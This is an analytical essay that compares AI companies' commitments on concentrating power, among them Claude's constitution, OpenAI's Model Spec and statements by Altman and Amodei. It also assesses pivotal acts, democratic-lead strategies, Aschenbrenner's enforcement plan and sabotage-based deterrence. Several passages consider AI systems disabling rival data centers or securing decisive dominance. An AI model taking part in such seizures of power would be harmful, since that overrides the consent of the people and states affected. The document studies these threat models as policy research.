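In Claude's constitution, Anthropic also tells Claude to refuse to "help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic makes the request. Anthropic compares Claude to a soldier who won't fire on peaceful protesters and an employee who won't break antitrust law. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay on the *California Law Review*'s website, calls this encouragement of conscientious objection the most striking part of the constitution. The idea makes sense because if AI replaces the people who now carry out orders, the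 AI has to be the one to refuse.

Much depends on what counts as "illegitimate". The soldier and the employee are easy cases because their orders are plainly wrong or illegal. Suppose instead that Anthropic and the US government asked Claude to disable a foreign data center because they believed a company there was about to lose control of its AI. Carrying out the order might be legal in the United States but a crime in the other country, and the order might be secret in both. Claude would have to judge whether it was legitimate mostly from what Anthropic and the officials said. The word "non-collaboratively" is also open to interpretation, since a group of states could collaborate with one another and still impose its will on everyone else.

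The constitution's top priority for Claude is that it not undermine Anthropic's legitimate decisions to shut it down or train a replacement. Claude may refuse to help with a power grab, but it therefore should not fight retraining. Retraining Claude to make it help would presumably not be legitimate, but Claude might not know why it was being retrained. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models, so a model it built for a special customer could follow different rules.

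The clause would still hinder anyone at Anthropic who wanted to misuse Claude. They would need a more obedient model, and the researchers asked to train it could refuse or tell someone.

### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI relies more on fixed rules. Its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, lists "red-line principles" for all uses of the models. One is that humanity should control how people use AI and how developers shape its behavior. OpenAI promises not to let anyone use its models to undermine human autonomy or erode "participation in civic processes". It also rules out using them for mass surveillance or to create cyber, biological or nuclear weapons.

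OpenAI's models follow a chain of command. OpenAI's root rules come first, and no customer or later message can override them. Next come OpenAI's other instructions, then those of businesses that build on its models, then those of users. If two root principles conflict, the model should do nothing, which is a sensible default when it can't tell whether it is helping with a coup.

OpenAI says it doesn't want models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, because that would put OpenAI "in the position of adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a fair concern, but the policy gives the model less room to object to OpenAI itself. OpenAI writes the root rules, and the model should generally obey requests that those rules don't cover. Anthropic's approach can cover cases that nobody foresaw, but it makes Claude's behavior harder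 to predict.

OpenAI also admits that the models it sells do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

### Altman on the "one to control AGI"

In April 2026, Altman wrote in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) that either a "small handful of companies" will hold power in the future by controlling superintelligence, or people will hold it in a decentralized way. He thinks the second is much better. He promised that OpenAI would resist the consolidation of power "in the hands of the few", and wrote that AI labs should not be the only ones to make the key decisions about AI. A few weeks later, he made a similar point about individuals when he told a jury that no one person should control AGI.

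Altman added that "no AI lab can ensure a good future alone". His examples were defenses against new pathogens and cyberattacks, which need many organizations to work together. His point was narrower than a rejection of a pivotal act by a single developer, though anyone who agrees with his statement has a reason to reject one.

Earlier that month, after an alleged arson attack on his home, Altman wrote about a "ring of power". PC Gamer reports that he meant "the totalizing philosophy of 'being the one to control AGI'", not AGI itself. In June, in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) also opposed concentrating power in a few governments or individuals.

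The Decoder noted that Altman's principles don't mention a market with many competing providers as one alternative to rule by a few companies. Altman writes mostly about giving people access to AGI, so OpenAI could remain a central provider and still present itself as spreading power. Even if a billion people used an OpenAI model every day, OpenAI alone could still control what the model did for them, what it cost, and who lost access.

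Altman also left himself an exception. He can imagine periods when OpenAI has to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", which presumably means restricting what people can do with its AI to keep them safe. That would be reasonable if a new model could help someone make a pathogen. But if OpenAI kept its strongest models to itself during an emergency, power would be most concentrated in its hands when it could most easily justify using it. Altman promises only to be open about when, how and why the principles change.

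### Amodei's warning about his own industry

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei puts AI companies fourth among those he fears might use AI to seize power. He finds it "somewhat awkward to say this as the CEO of an AI company". He writes that the companies have the data centers, the models and the expertise, and that some are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people.

Amodei thinks that much of what a company would have to do to build an AI autocracy would be illegal or "exceedingly suspicious", because companies lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. But he says a company could, for example, use its products to "brainwash" its customers.

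According to Fortune (2026), he told an interviewer the following month that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power was concentrating in the industry "almost overnight, almost by accident".

Amodei doubts that ordinary corporate governance can handle this, because its purpose is to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud. He wants the public to watch AI companies carefully, along with their ties to government, which he considers necessary but in need of limits. He also suggests that companies publicly promise not to do certain things:

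- Build or stockpile military hardware privately.
- Let single individuals use large amounts of compute in unaccountable ways.
- Use their AI products as propaganda to manipulate public opinion in their favor.

The compute promise may be the most useful of these. An executive with enough chips could set thousands of AI agents to work on a private plan without having to tell anyone else. A company could record who uses its compute and let outside evaluators inspect the records. OpenAI has made a commitment that partly matches the propaganda promise. It says it will never use hidden instructions in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity.

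Amodei wrote only that there "may also be value" in such promises, and he did not make them on Anthropic's behalf in the essay.

Amodei also describes how a few people could gain control without seizing it. If AI makes ordinary workers unnecessary, they lose the economic leverage that helps sustain democracy, and a small group of very rich people could effectively control government policy. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2 percent of the US economy. The same share today would be about $600 billion, and Musk's fortune had already passed that. Amodei thinks AI could produce personal fortunes in the trillions.

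His remedies include progressive taxation and philanthropy, and he wants those who lead the AI boom to give away "both their wealth and their power". Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth. That pledge covers only money, so they could fulfil it and still run the company.

### Do the promises cover acting for a government?

In a hypothetical case, a company believes that a careless foreign rival is about to build AI that nobody can control. The company's own AI could break into the rival's data centers and destroy the model. The table compares the company's managers secretly deciding to do this with an elected government ordering it under its own laws.

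| Statement | Managers decide in secret | Elected government gives the order |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's constitution | Claude should probably refuse | Depends on whether Claude considers the order legitimate |
| OpenAI's red lines | Forbidden if the attack involves creating a cyber weapon | The same, because the red lines make no exception for governments |
| Altman's principles | Against them, because an AI lab alone made a key decision | Arguably consistent with them, because an elected government decided |
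| Amodei's suggested promises | Not covered, unless one person used the compute unaccountably | Not covered |

The companies' statements are a much better guide to how they would respond to a secret plot to seize control than to how they would respond to a government order, and the order is more likely. Anthropic supplies AI to American defense and intelligence agencies, and the limits Amodei would set on democracies' use of AI mostly protect those countries' own citizens.

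Government involvement also weakens the best outside check, which is criminal prosecution. Prosecutors could charge managers who hacked a rival on their own, whatever the company's principles allowed, but a government that had ordered the attack would be unlikely to prosecute them.

### Who could hold a company to its word?

Anthropic wrote Claude's constitution, trains Claude to follow it, and can amend it, though the name "constitution" suggests a document that binds the people in charge. In a country with a working constitution, courts can rule against the government. Lawfare objects that Anthropic has borrowed the symbolic authority of public law for "what remains a corporate product", and that the company keeps ultimate authority over Claude.

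Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is too early to make the constitution hard to change. He calls it "at best a second draft" on some of the hardest questions people have ever asked, and expects circumstances to change quickly. He is right about most of the document, but Anthropic could still make the passage about its own conduct harder to change, for example by requiring the consent of its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

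OpenAI has published similar doubts about written promises. Dean Ball works on its Strategic Futures team, which studies how to preserve individual rights as AI advances. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) begins with James Madison's question of whether "parchment barriers" are enough to hold back "the encroaching spirit of power". Madison thought they were not, and wanted branches of government that could check one another. The post is Ball's personal view, but the question applies as much to OpenAI's principles as to a government's.

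The companies' record gives some reason for doubt. Google dropped its pledge not to build AI weapons and refused DeepMind's founders the independence they wanted, and Anthropic has loosened its safety policy. Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for that change, thinks specific commitments were a mistake and prefers aspirational goals, according to Mowshowitz.

Karnofsky's view is easier to defend for safety measures, whose burden nobody can predict, than for a promise not to seize power. An honest company can easily keep that promise in normal times, but will find it hard to keep when it believes that only its own drastic action can prevent a catastrophe, which is the situation pivotal acts are meant for. A company that wants others to trust it in that situation has to bind itself beforehand.

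### What have employees written about pivotal acts?

In August 2022, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team responded to a list by Yudkowsky of reasons to expect disaster from AGI. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* presents their own views, not DeepMind's, and does not attach names to individual comments. One of the claims they disagreed with most was that a pivotal act is necessary. They accepted that the acute risk period has to end, but not that it must end through "a discrete unilateral action by a small number of actors".

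One of them mostly agreed with Yudkowsky but disliked the word "act" because it sounds like a single fast move. They thought a strategy that people could understand, carried out at human speed, would probably be enough. Another thought humans could end the period without an AGI.

The harshest critic thought an AGI could be better used, for example, to explain the risks of misaligned AI or work out better regulation. Yudkowsky pictures a tiny group of people responsible for saving the world. The critic thought this was nearly backwards, because a tiny group would want to build a dangerously ambitious AGI and most of the world would prefer that they didn't.

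The team was divided over whether cooperation could replace a pivotal act. One member thought worldwide cooperation would be very difficult, but that Western AI labs could cooperate and that doing so might end the acute risk period or at least buy time. Amodei's call in 2026 for democracies to pace AI development together rests on a similar hope. The team saw the underlying question as whether cooperation is so hard that it would require an AGI to deploy powerful new technology. If it is, Yudkowsky's argument becomes much stronger.

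All this was three months before ChatGPT came out, so the eight may have changed their minds since.

Karnofsky, of Anthropic, has worked on the same problem in other terms. Before joining the company, he divided the task in two: making the first very powerful AI systems safe, and then solving a "deployment problem", reducing the risk that anyone in the world deploys a dangerous one. The second part resembles ending the acute risk period, but it doesn't assume that one actor will do it. In a July 2025 interview, after he had joined, he said a frontier company can reduce risk by developing cheap safety measures for others to copy, trying out policies that regulators could require, and gathering evidence about what AI can do, none of which involves forcing another developer to stop.

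Other employees have written about narrower questions. Sam Bowman, who leads a technical safety research group at Anthropic, published his personal "best guess" at what a developer in its position must achieve for superhuman AI to go well. He said he focused on technical research and averting catastrophic risks because of his role. He wrote little about who should restrain other developers, perhaps only because strategy is someone else's responsibility.

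### What does silence mean?

OpenAI's Charter, Altman's 2026 principles and Amodei's discussion of who might seize power do not mention pivotal acts, although people at both OpenAI and Anthropic have known about the idea. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment stress-testing, used to work at MIRI, which built a strategy around it. Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, debated pivotal acts with Yudkowsky in a conversation published in February 2022.

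Confidentiality is one likely reason the companies haven't said more about whether they would seize control themselves. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, once asked LessWrong readers what the company should do differently. He promised to read every answer but said he probably wouldn't reply, "to avoid revealing anything private". One reader asked how Anthropic thought winning the race to AGI would lead to long-term security. A pivotal act or pivotal process would be the step connecting the two. The reader conceded that there might be "no politically feasible way to communicate honestly about this".

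A company's silence about pivotal acts is poor evidence of whether it rejects them. Even a denial would invite questions about its plans, so a company that rejects them has little to gain from raising the subject. A company considering one would have a stronger reason to keep quiet, because an announcement would alarm its rivals and its government.

The clause about Anthropic in Claude's constitution is better evidence. Leaders planning to take power for themselves would be foolish to teach their model to refuse to help and publish the instruction, because they would have to retrain the model in front of employees who had read the original. But the clause is weaker evidence about an action that Anthropic's leaders considered defensive and legitimate, since they could order it without believing they had broken their promise.

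## Is a democratic lead a pivotal act in other words?

A democratic lead of the kind that Anthropic and OpenAI have argued for would constrain rivals much as a pivotal act would, but it is meant to protect against a different danger. In the most ambitious version, Amodei's entente strategy, democracies would use a temporary advantage to impose a lasting limit on what other countries can do, whether or not those countries agree. A pivotal act would also impose a lasting limit, but its purpose would be to stop anyone from building AI that nobody can control. The entente targets authoritarian governments and leaves American companies free to build such AI, so it is closer to an attempt to gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage.

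### Who has made the comparison?

Few writers have directly compared these plans with pivotal acts. A LessWrong post, *AI researchers don't understand the state*, makes the comparison for AI companies. Researchers often join a company they consider one of the "good guys" to help it win the race. The post argues that the winner would then have to perform a pivotal act, because otherwise someone else could deploy a misaligned AI a month later and kill everyone. But stopping every other developer would, according to the post, require control of all the world's governments, which raises the question of why governments would let a company gain it.

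This is a good argument against anyone who expects a careful company to win and then leave everyone else alone. But it exaggerates what a pivotal act requires, because some of Arbital's examples, such as running copies of alignment researchers at high speed, don't involve controlling any government. The entente strategy also answers part of the objection by giving governments the leading role. The US government might welcome an American lead, but the Chinese government would still have strong reason to resist it.

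Others have come close to the comparison without using the term "pivotal act". In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark wrote that some people privately call the entente "hegemony" or "crush China". He didn't name them, and both labels describe dominance over other countries more than protection from dangerous AI.

*Was Anthropic that strategically incompetent?* quotes a March 2025 outline of Anthropic's strategy by the LessWrong writer Raemon. According to the outline, Anthropic wants to secure a lead over China, perhaps slow down briefly when models become dangerous, and then invent superintelligence and use it to "solve a bunch of problems". Raemon contrasted this plan with a global moratorium that other countries agree to. The outline is an outsider's reconstruction, but its steps are much the same as those in MIRI's 2017 plan for ending the acute risk period.

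None of these writers went through the companies' plans one by one, so the rest of the comparison, including the verdicts in the table, is this report's own.

### What the two have in common

A democratic lead and a pivotal act both depend on acting before an opportunity closes. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that China was several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity, and that the "critical period" for building powerful AI would very likely fall within those years. He saw "no reason to give a giant boost" to China's AI industry during that period (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). In May Anthropic wrote that there was "only a limited period of time to set the conditions of the competition".

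Both are also meant to have effects that outlast the lead. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991". In Anthropic's favorable scenario for 2028, "the democracy-led international order is anchored" while the world adapts to transformative AI.

The most important similarity is that rivals don't get to decide. Anthropic calls a lead a "fundamental prerequisite" for democracies to get "favorable terms with authoritarian states". A much stronger party can make a generous offer that still leaves the other side no real choice. Under the entente strategy, a country that refused would lose access to advanced chips, miss out on the benefits of powerful AI, and face armed forces it could not match.

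The rules would not be the same for everyone either. Amodei wants "guardrails for everyone", but he also wants to "empower 'good' actors to keep 'bad' actors in check". Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, called this view of international relations "shockingly simplistic" and pointed to the United States' own recent aggression against other countries. It also criticized the word "entente", the name of the alliance of Britain, France and Russia that fought Germany in the First World War.

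One objection to pivotal acts is that a single group would impose its will on the world. The same objection applies to the entente, although that group is larger and mostly elected.

### Where they differ

Defenders of a democratic lead can say that elected governments would take the decisive steps, and that voters could remove those governments. This makes the plan more legitimate than a secret operation by a company, but it could still be a pivotal act, since governments can carry those out too. American voters also can't consent on behalf of people in China.

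A democratic lead and a pivotal act differ more in their means. Export controls work slowly, and governments can easily undo them. In April 2025 the Trump administration announced a ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chips to China, then reversed it a few months later. In December it said it would allow sales of two far more powerful chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Lawfare describes this as a departure from the long-standing American position that national security export controls are not negotiable.

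Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that Trump scrapped Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which was meant to preserve America's "decisive first-mover advantage" by restricting access to American chips. He then put a 25 percent tariff on the chips he allowed, while Congress pushed for tighter controls. The policy also depends on the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan, which have their own interests in the chip trade. A pivotal act has to keep working even if the people behind it lose interest, and these controls probably wouldn't.

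But export controls are only part of the entente strategy. Amodei also wants "robust military superiority" based on AI. A coalition with that superiority could impose lasting limits on its rivals without controlling the supply of chips.

A country that turned down the coalition's offer could still build AI with its own engineers and data centers, though more slowly. The most forceful kind of pivotal act would take that ability away. The entente is less drastic but also does less to prevent a catastrophe, since a slow and careless project can still lose control of its AI.

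The biggest difference is the danger each is meant to remove. A pivotal act would protect humanity from uncontrollable AI, whoever builds it, whereas a democratic lead would protect democracies from authoritarian power and leave domestic competitors free to build. OpenAI counts competition between companies as a safeguard because it "helps prevent a concentration of power". In Anthropic's favorable scenario for 2028, a small number of companies lead the world, all of them in the United States. Suppose there are four, each with an independent 10 percent chance of losing control of its AI. The chance that at least one loses control is about 34 percent, however far behind China is.

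The entente could therefore succeed completely without ending the acute risk period, so a supporter of pivotal acts would find it inadequate. Amodei might answer that a coalition with a secure lead could at least regulate its own companies, and he has asked Congress for a law that would do so. But a lead doesn't by itself produce such a law, and American companies have often cited competition with China as a reason not to pass one.

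### Six plans and four questions

The table asks of each plan who acts, by what means, with whose consent, and how long the result lasts.

| Plan | Who acts | By what means | With whose consent | How long it lasts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pitch deck, 2023 | A few leading companies | Revenue, compute and better models | Investors and customers | Perhaps for good, if nobody can catch up | Not a pivotal act |
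| Entente strategy, 2024 | A coalition of democracies | Chip limits, military superiority and shared benefits | Members agree freely, rivals under pressure | Meant to be permanent | The closest to one |
| Lead of 12 to 24 months, 2026 | The US government and its allies | Export controls and action against distillation | Allies, but not China | While the controls hold, or longer if the lead compounds | Could prepare for one |
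| OpenAI's "democratic AI", 2024–25 | American companies with government help | Data centers, exports and chip controls | Customer countries, but not China | While customers stay | Not a pivotal act |
| Hassabis's joint final stage | Leading developers and a standards body | A slowdown and shared research | Every developer that joins | The last years before AGI | A pivotal process, if everyone joins |
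| Pacing plans, 2026 | Rival companies, Congress and perhaps China | Evaluators, capability limits and laws | Companies first, then voters and other governments | Until safety work catches up | Part of a pivotal process |

The deck predicts that followers won't be able to afford to compete. But nobody would be stopping them from building dangerous AI, so the prediction could come true without making the world safer.

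The entente strategy comes closest to a pivotal act because it combines pressure on rivals with a result that is meant to be permanent. It is still not one, because it does nothing about dangerous AI inside the coalition and needs many governments to cooperate for years.

The lead of 12 to 24 months would let democracies bargain with China or coerce it, and Anthropic's paper favors bargaining. The paper also calls an overwhelming AI advantage "a powerful deterrent to aggression". Such deterrence discourages China from attacking, but not from building AI.

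OpenAI's plan is mainly to compete for customers. The exception is its proposal for "global bans" on Huawei's chips and other infrastructure aligned with the Chinese Communist Party, which would override the choices of countries that wanted to buy them.

Hassabis's current idea depends on agreement, so it counts as a pivotal process. The older version that Mallaby describes, in which one laboratory would develop AGI on humanity's behalf, was much closer to a pivotal act. Neither version makes clear what would happen afterwards to developers who didn't join and kept building AI.

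The pacing plans would postpone the danger without ending it. OpenAI's plan starts with self-restraint. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to commit to this. A pivotal act is a plan for dealing with a lab that refuses to make that commitment.

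China's consent is also far from certain. Fudan University in Shanghai interprets Anthropic's idea of a pause as a synchronized suspension across several countries, which would have to include the United States and China and allow effective verification. It also sees the idea as part of a broader Anthropic strategy including defense work, cybersecurity and lobbying. A Chinese official who shares that view might reasonably suspect that Anthropic wants the pause for its own advantage.

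### When a lead turns into an act

Whether a democratic lead amounts to a pivotal act could depend on how it is used, even if the technology is the same. Suppose a coalition is 18 months ahead and offers China advanced chips in return for inspections of its largest data centers. China can refuse and keep building, so this is bargaining. If China refuses and the coalition then announces that it will use its AI to disable any uninspected data center above a certain size, this is a pivotal act by a group of governments, provided the coalition can carry out the threat for as long as the danger lasts.

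The coalition and its lead are the same in both cases, but the penalty for refusing is different. A government could switch from one penalty to the other in a single meeting, for example because its intelligence services reported that a Chinese lab was about to lose control of a model. Leaders who sincerely planned to bargain in 2026 might conclude in 2028 that they no longer could. So even honest promises about how a coalition will use its lead give weak protection to the countries outside it.

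A ban that applied only to China would leave American companies free to cause the same disaster. A coalition that cared mainly about uncontrollable AI would inspect its own data centers under the same rules. That would make the ban a more complete pivotal act, and probably easier for other countries to accept.

The entente would become a pivotal process if the coalition invited China to help write the rules before gaining an overwhelming lead, and accepted Chinese inspectors at American companies. Amodei's June 2026 version moved slightly in this direction by letting countries qualify partly on the basis of how they use AI.

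Pacing could also become coercive. If the United States and China agreed on a limit and then forced it on everyone else, as Tegmark's plan would allow, they would be taking part in a pivotal process. But a company in France or India that had no say in the limit would see it as a pivotal act by two governments.

### Aschenbrenner's case for a healthy lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is more explicit than the companies about enforcement. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he argues that America should get ahead and then "enforce safety norms on the rest of the world".

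Aschenbrenner expects the lead to be overwhelming. He compares it to the 1991 Gulf War, when the American-led coalition had a technological advantage of 20 to 30 years over Iraq. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because AI would compress decades of military research into a few years. The leader might even be able to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them.

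On safety, he argues that developers may need to stop for six months in the middle of an "intelligence explosion", his term for very fast recursive self-improvement, to make sure they can still control their systems. With a two-year lead, they could "cash in" part of it and still be a year and a half ahead, but if the lead were only two months, they would have "no margin at all for safety" and would almost certainly keep racing.

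Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China and other adversaries a deal. It would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits with them, and they would accept limits on dangerous technology. This is gentler than the original entente strategy in one way, because Aschenbrenner wouldn't ask China to stop competing with democracy. But his plan is closer to a pivotal act, since it aims to stop dangerous technology from spreading and would be backed by force.

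Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful" because he thinks arms control lasts only if cheating gains little. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could cut their arsenals safely because each kept thousands of nuclear weapons, so secretly building some more would not have let either side win. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country could win by secretly breaking the treaty.

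This is a serious objection to any agreement without inspections. But his own deal would also need them, because China could secretly restart its program after signing. His plan adds more power to punish cheating, which works only if someone detects the cheating in time.

The history of nuclear weapons supports his plan less than he suggests. He writes that America's approach, which combined help with peaceful uses, a nonproliferation regime and American military power, is "the only path that's been shown to work". But when the United States had a nuclear monopoly, the Soviet Union rejected its proposal for international control. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came in 1968, almost two decades after the monopoly ended, and the two superpowers negotiated it together when each had thousands of weapons. The treaty is therefore better evidence for an agreement between rivals than for terms set by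 a winner, although American protection did help by giving allies such as West Germany a reason not to build their own bombs.

Nobody could enforce the guarantee of noninterference, either, if the United States had what Aschenbrenner calls "complete dominance". A later president could decide that repression in China was intolerable, or that Chinese laboratories were still too dangerous, and break the guarantee. Chinese leaders would foresee this and trust the guarantee less the further behind they fell.

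Aschenbrenner's best answer is that a close race would be worse. Even an unreliable offer from a careful leader might be better than two governments rushing through the most dangerous period because each fears the other. The strength of this answer depends on how large a lead is available. With the best Chinese models only a few months behind in late 2026, Aschenbrenner's plan requires the United States to race for a larger lead before it can be careful.

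### Would rivals let it happen?

Aschenbrenner admits in a footnote that countries falling behind would have "a big incentive" to disable the leader's data centers before its lead became permanent. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, built a doctrine on that incentive with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, in their March 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. The doctrine, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), is an argument against seeking dominance at all.

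AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* sets out the reasoning in three steps. Whoever controls superintelligence alone will probably dominate the world. Major powers understand this and watch one another's projects closely. A power that sees a rival getting close to superintelligence will therefore sabotage the rival's project. Wildeford explains the first step in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, saying that superintelligence could speed up AI development, cyberwarfare and military research all at once, and that together these might overcome even a nuclear-armed opponent.

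If the reasoning is right, a democratic lead could be safe only while it stayed too small to threaten China's survival. That is a problem for any plan that relies on a large lead to get China to negotiate.

Wang had sounded much more eager to win a few weeks earlier. Transformer reports that the day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, he ran a full-page newspaper advertisement that read "America Must Win the AI War". The advertisement doesn't necessarily contradict the paper, which also favors chip restrictions and more American chipmaking. A country can try to stay competitive without trying to become unbeatable. But its rivals have to be able to tell which it is doing, and the doctrine's critics doubt that they can.

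AI Frontiers argues that poor visibility undermines the doctrine's logic and stability. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 10 of every 100 large AI projects are real bids for dominance. Chinese intelligence detects nine of them but also wrongly flags 20 percent of the 90 ordinary projects, or 18. If China attacked all 27 flagged projects, two-thirds of the attacks would hit ordinary projects, and any of the 27 attacks could start a war.

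*The Jackpot Jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong* objects that the doctrine has no Nash equilibrium, a situation in which neither side could do better by changing only its own behavior. It predicts more miscalculation as a result. Nuclear deterrence is steadier because each side knows it would lose its cities even if it struck first. Sabotaging a data center may only delay a project, leaving the victim time to rebuild in secret and retaliate.

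These objections make it doubtful that sabotage would keep the peace, but a large lead could still be dangerous. Deterrence can fail whether or not China attacks. Some more invented numbers illustrate when an attack would be most tempting. Suppose China would lose 100 points if America gained lasting dominance, and 15 points from retaliation if it attacked. Ignoring retaliation, China's expected gain from attacking is 100 times the chance that America would otherwise become dominant, times the chance that the attack would prevent this.

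| US lead | Chance of lasting US dominance if China does nothing | Chance that an attack prevents it | China's gain from attacking, before retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 60% | 6 points |
| Medium | 50% | 50% | 25 points |
| Very large | 90% | 10% | 9 points |

China would benefit from attacking only if the American lead were medium-sized. When the lead is small, there is little to prevent, and when it is very large, the United States can protect itself. Aschenbrenner mostly considers a very large lead, which would leave China no option but to accept terms. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider the danger of reaching that point. Both could be right, and nobody knows whether a lead of 12 to 24 months would be small, medium or very large.

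This favors making the offer early, while the lead is still small, even though Aschenbrenner and Amodei both expect better terms later. It also favors letting rivals see more. Anthropic has published the size of the lead it wants, so Chinese planners have a reason to expect a bid for dominance, but they cannot check whether one is under way. Inspectors trusted by both governments could reduce false alarms, though they would also help China find the right data center to attack.

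*AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* tries to make deterrence less of a contest between two powers. It proposes that countries such as France and Britain form a coalition, open to any country, and announce in advance roughly what would make them act against an AI project. It argues that this would make coordinated pauses easier. The coalition would deliberately leave its thresholds for action ambiguous, which might discourage a developer from going right up to them but would also make them easier to cross by accident.

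By the four questions, deterrence through sabotage partly resembles a pivotal act, because a government uses force to stop someone else's AI project without asking for consent. Unlike a pivotal act, its result lasts only until the victim rebuilds, so the government has to be ready to attack again. The American nuclear threat that Russell and von Neumann favored in the 1940s had the same weakness, although only one country could have made that threat.
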